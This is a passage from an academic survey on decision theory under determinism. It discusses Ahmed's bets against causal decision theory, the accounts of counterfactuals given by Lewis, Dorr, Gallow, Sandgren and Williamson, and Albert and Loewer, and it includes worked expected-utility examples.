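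Ahmed uses Lewis's miracle to make the advice look worse. Bet 1 is like a bet at ten to one that the laws of nature are about to fail. If Suzie raises her hand and P is true, she wins $10, but this combination requires a violation of the laws. If she raises her hand and P is false, the laws hold and she loses $1.

Cian Dorr rejects the second claim instead. In *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (2016), he argues that if anything had happened differently, history would have been different all the way back, though usually only very slightly until shortly before the event. On this view, if Suzie had raised her hand, the laws would still have held and the world in 10 million BC would have been one that leads to her raising it, so P would have been false and she would have lost $1. Schwarz points out in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* that CDT combined with Dorr's view gives the verdicts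 Ahmed wants.

Gallow shows that each view has a bet that embarrasses it. The agent is certain that the laws are deterministic and that nothing ever violates them. Bets a and b have the following payoffs:

| | No miracle | A miracle |
|---|---|---|
| Bet a | $10 | $0 |
| Bet b | $1 | $11 |

The agent should obviously take bet a. But if she takes a, Lewis's account implies that taking b would have involved a miracle and paid $11. If she takes b, the account implies that taking a would have involved a miracle and paid nothing. Bet b looks better by $1 in both cases, so CDT recommends it.

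The same problem arises for Dorr's account if we replace "no miracle" with "the initial conditions were c", where c is a description the agent is certain is correct. If she takes a, Dorr's account implies that if she had taken b, the initial conditions would have been different and b would have paid $11. Again, b looks better by $1 whichever bet she takes. Dorr's view therefore helps Suzie, who doesn't know which past she has, but not someone who is certain what the past was like.

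In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz explains that we would like to hold fixed everything outside the agent's control while we vary her choice, but the distant past and the laws are both outside her control and together entail her choice. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Adam Elga argues that this problem affects a wide range of theories that evaluate acts by *supposing* them. He argues that none of these theories can always tell an agent both to endorse the laws that her evidence favours and to prefer an act that does better under every hypothesis about the distant past. Fusco replies that Elga's proof requires the causal theorist to handle both problems by supposition, and that an agent whose probabilities change as she makes up her mind can avoid this.

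### Keeping the past and the laws

Gallow accepts all three claims and instead gives up the rule for combining them. In his theory, a counterfactual is true if it holds in some correct causal model after an intervention on the variable in its "if" part.

Schwarz works through the theory in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*. Let B be 1 if the agent takes a bet that she actually declines, and let M be 1 if a miracle occurs. Neither variable causes the other, so setting B to 1 leaves M at 0. If she had taken the bet, then, no law would have been violated. Let C be 1 if the initial conditions were the actual ones. In a second model with only B and C, setting B to 1 leaves C at 1, so the past would have been the same.

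We can't put all three variables into one model, because a correct model requires every combination of its variables' values to be possible, and if M is 0 and C is 1, then B has to be 0. Gallow's theory therefore implies that the laws would have held, and it implies that the past would have been the same, but it doesn't imply that *both* would have been true together.

This gives the sensible answer to each of Gallow's two bets, but Schwarz raises eleven objections. One concerns bets that depend on both the laws and the initial conditions. Suppose one bet pays $1 if there is no miracle and costs $1 if there is, and another pays $1 if the initial conditions are the same and costs $1 if they differ. A package of the two pays $2 if there is no miracle and the initial conditions are the same, costs $2 if there is a miracle and they differ, and otherwise pays nothing. No single model covers the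 package, so the theory seems unable to recommend it, even though the agent should accept each bet in it.

Schwarz also worries that slightly different variables give absurd results. Suppose the form of the laws leaves open one constant, which could be 0 or 1 and is actually 1. With the same initial conditions, a value of 0 would have led to a history in which some terrible event never happened and the agent now bets that it didn't. A model can hold the initial conditions and the form of the laws fixed, but not the constant. If we then set her act to "bets", the model implies that the event would never have happened. In the comments, Gallow replied to several of the objections, suggesting for example that only reasonably natural variables can stand in causal relations, which may exclude some contrived models.

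The objection about the package is serious for a theory of choice, because an agent needs a value for a whole outcome and not just for its parts. It is also unclear how far the theory helps Suzie, because her trouble came from holding the past fixed and Gallow wants to keep it fixed.

### Leaving out what the laws forbid

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, keep Lewis's counterfactuals but tell the agent to ignore some of them. "If I raised my hand, I would win $10" may be true, but Suzie knows she can't win that $10 without a violation of the laws, so it would be wishful to act on it. Their *Selective Causal Decision Theory* has three steps:

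1. For each act, cross out the states in which doing it would violate the laws.
2. Rescale the probabilities of the remaining states so that they add up to 1.
3. Calculate the act's expected utility from those states, and choose the act with the highest total.

For Bet 1, Suzie crosses out P, which leaves a sure loss of $1. For Bet 2, she crosses out "not P", which leaves a sure gain of $1. In Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor, the agent crosses out nothing and takes both boxes, as in ordinary CDT.

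Crossing out individual outcomes helps in cases where each state forbids one act but leaves a choice between others:

| | P (forbids A₁) | Q (forbids A₂) | R (forbids A₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| A₂ | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| A₃ | $10 | $10 | $0 |

If P is 90% likely and the other two states 5% each, ordinary CDT gives A₁ an expected value of $90 and the other two acts $9.50 each. But nobody who does A₁ can get the $100. The selective theory gives A₁ an expected value of $0 and the other two acts $10 each.

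This case also counts against James Joyce's view that Suzie doesn't face a decision. According to Joyce, an agent is only finding out what she will do if each of her states entails a single act. Agents can ordinarily use coarser states, such as "rain" and "no rain", which leave their acts open. Suzie can't, because her winnings depend on what the past determines. Sandgren and Williamson object that caring about a fact shouldn't stop someone from having a choice, and that in the three-act case every state leaves two acts open.

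The selective theory and EDT give the same figures for Suzie, but Sandgren and Williamson argue that they are different theories. In their view, Suzie excludes an outcome because the laws rule it out, not because her act would be bad news. This difference leads the two theories to disagree about Newcomb's problem.

A harder question is how sure the agent must be that an outcome violates the laws. Sandgren and Williamson consider requiring certainty, high confidence or knowledge, and don't choose between them. If the theory requires certainty, a Suzie who is 99.99% sure of determinism should take Bet 1, which is worth $9 more under CDT, while one who is completely sure should take Bet 2, which is worth $2 more under the selective theory. The advice changes at a point where the theory assigns the two bets very different values, which makes this cutoff harder to defend than the one for imperfect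 copies in the prisoner's dilemma, where both acts were worth the same.

Boris Kment has proposed a mixture of CDT and EDT that is also meant to give the causal answer in Newcomb's problem and the evidential answer in Ahmed's cases. Any such mixture needs a principled reason to count Suzie's act as evidence about P while ignoring the evidence that taking one box gives about what the box contains.

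### Holding the coarse state fixed

The philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer start from statistical mechanics, which explains heat and the behaviour of gases and other large systems in terms of their particles. A *microstate* specifies the position and momentum of every particle. A *macrostate* specifies only coarse quantities, such as the temperature and density in each small region, so a vast number of microstates realise it. The entropy of a macrostate measures how many microstates realise it.

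If we treat all the microstates of an ice cube in warm water as equally likely, we can correctly predict that the ice will melt. But the basic laws work equally well in both directions of time, so the same assumption implies that the ice cube formed spontaneously out of lukewarm water. To block this inference, Albert and Loewer add the *Past Hypothesis*, which says that the universe began in a particular macrostate of very low entropy. The laws, the Past Hypothesis and a uniform probability distribution over the microstates compatible with that hypothesis together make up what they call the "Mentaculus".

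Loewer, in *Counterfactuals and the second law*, uses this package to say what would follow from a decision. He assumes that a decision is an event in the brain too small for the macrostate to settle, so that several decisions are open relative to the macrostate, much as List's agent had several acts open at the level of psychology. Let M be the macrostate when the agent decides and D a possible decision. Then "if I decided D, the probability of B would be x" is true when:

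P(B | M, D, laws, Past Hypothesis) = x

We can work this out in four steps:

1. Take all the microstates compatible with the present macrostate.
2. Discard those that did not develop from the low-entropy beginning.
3. Keep those in which the agent makes decision D.
4. Follow the laws forwards or backwards from each, and find the proportion in which B happens.

If we suppose that President Nixon had decided to press the nuclear button, nearly all the remaining microstates lead to war, and none of them involves a miracle.

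Loewer extends the method to events that aren't decisions, such as a forest fire starting at noon. We go back to the latest time at which a small difference could have led to a fire, and condition on the fire from there. Fires starting in different places might destroy different houses, so he suggests averaging over the ways the fire could have started. The cholesterol example needed the same kind of average over realisers, but here the weights come from physics rather than from the modeller.

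### Why the past mostly stays the same

A footprint on a beach is a record of someone walking there, provided the sand was soft beforehand. Albert calls this softness a "ready condition". The Past Hypothesis, which says that the universe began in a low-entropy state, plays the same role for the whole universe. Given that beginning, nearly every microstate that contains the footprint also has a walker in its past.

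The present macrostate is full of traces of the past, including buildings, newspapers and memories. When we vary a decision, we hold these traces fixed, so the large-scale events they record remain nearly certain. The macrostate contains no comparable traces of the future, so a small difference in the brain can grow into a large difference later.

Under deterministic laws, if Nixon had pressed the button, the microscopic past would have been different all the way back to the beginning. Loewer accepts this but denies that it lets anyone control the past. In his view, controlling something by a decision requires both a correlation between the two and knowledge of that correlation. We don't know in which microscopic respects the past would have been different, so we can't make use of the difference.

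Events that left no trace are more troublesome. *Backward Causation* (Stradis, 2022) explains that on Albert's account, one event causes another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose that Atlantis existed, that nothing now records it, and that someone keeps their fingers still. If they had clicked their fingers instead, the macrostate would still contain no trace of Atlantis, so Atlantis would probably not have existed. Keeping still therefore seems to have caused Atlantis to exist. Albert replies that nobody could ever detect such a case, because without traces we would have no reason to believe in Atlantis.

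Stradis thinks this leaves far too much backward causation. If a carp splashed in the Yangtze during the Tang dynasty and left no trace, everything anyone does today would help to cause the splash. He replies that traces spread out and become hard to recognise but rarely disappear. Loewer's answer is simpler and better suited to someone making a choice. The probability that Atlantis existed is equally low whether or not you lift a finger.

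Mathias Frisch objects with the example of a pianist playing from memory a piece in which a section repeats with a different ending. She has lost track of whether she is on the first or second time through, but she plays reliably. If she decides to play the second ending, that is strong evidence that she has already played the first. Her decision then seems to make a difference to a large-scale event in the past, and she knows about the correlation. A defender of the view he criticises can say that the full macrostate still contains traces of what she played, in her brain or in the room, and that these stay fixed. But this defence relies on traces that she can't read while deciding.

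Lewis, Albert and Loewer all want a method for evaluating counterfactuals that makes no reference to past or future, so that any asymmetry comes from the world rather than the method. In *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, Fernandes questions this aim and asks why we should care about the counterfactuals a given method produces. On a branchpoint approach, we let history depart from its actual course at some point before the supposed event, and justify doing so by what counterfactuals are for. This gives up the attempt to derive the direction of time from the method, but an agent who only wants to choose well may not need that derivation.

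In *The Consequence Argument Meets the Mentaculus*, Loewer (2020) also uses the account to answer van Inwagen's consequence argument against free will. He thinks Lewis's reply was on the right track but relied on a defective theory of counterfactuals. Lewis accepted that a law would have been broken if he had acted otherwise, but denied that he could break one. Loewer's account suggests a parallel reply: if someone had decided otherwise, the microscopic past would have been different, but it doesn't follow that they can control the past. An incompatibilist can still insist on holding the exact past fixed, as Birch did against List.

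### Suzie's bet at the coarse level

Nobody seems to have applied the Albert–Loewer account to Ahmed's bet in print, so the result here is an inference from Loewer's formula and not a claim that he makes. Assume that the macrostate leaves both of Suzie's decisions open. Every microstate in which she decides to raise her hand developed lawfully from a past that leads to her raising it, so P is false in all of them. P is true in every microstate in which she decides to lower it. Therefore:

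EU(Bet 1) = 0 × 10 + 1 × (−1) = −$1
EU(Bet 2) = 1 × 1 + 0 × (−10) = $1

She should take Bet 2. The account agrees with Dorr's here because both keep the laws and let the microscopic past vary.

The bet undermines Loewer's reason for denying that we control the past. Suzie can't describe the microstate of the world in 10 million BC, but she knows that P is true if and only if she lowers her hand. Her decision is therefore correlated with P, and she knows it is, so by Loewer's definition she controls whether P was true. Loewer could accept this as a harmless oddity, since P is a very unusual fact about the past. If he instead adds a condition to rule out such control, a causal theorist may ask Suzie to hold P fixed again, which leads back to Bet 1.

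The account can differ from EDT in Newcomb's problem, where the money in the box is part of the macrostate. Suppose the agent gives each macrostate that might be actual a weight that doesn't depend on her act. If the predictor is fallible and both decisions are open, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each of these macrostates. So the account can recommend both boxes in Newcomb's problem and Bet 2 to Suzie, the combination that Sandgren and Williamson wanted.

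But the advice then depends on whether a fact about the past has left a trace in the macrostate. Suppose that an ancient predictor, right 99% of the time, carved "raise" or "lower" on a stone that has been buried ever since. Billie now offers the same payoffs on whether the stone says "lower". The carving is part of the macrostate, so Suzie holds it fixed and takes Bet 1. People who do this lose 89 cents on average, while people who take Bet 2 gain 89 cents. A causal theorist will accept that result, as in Newcomb's problem, but it is strange that a buried stone Suzie can't see should reverse the advice.

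The line between coarse and fine also matters when a hidden cause affects both a choice and its result. In the café, one explanation of the woman's bad night was a slight restlessness that tipped her towards coffee and kept her awake. If the restlessness is large enough to be part of the macrostate, Loewer's method holds it fixed and correctly treats the coffee as harmless. If it is microscopic, it varies with her decision, and the method implies that she would sleep badly if she ordered coffee. Such cases may be rare, because a microscopic difference would have to influence both her decision and her sleep in a regular way. But Loewer accepts many ways of drawing the boundary of a macrostate, and in a case like this one, whether the method treats the coffee as harmless can depend on which is used.
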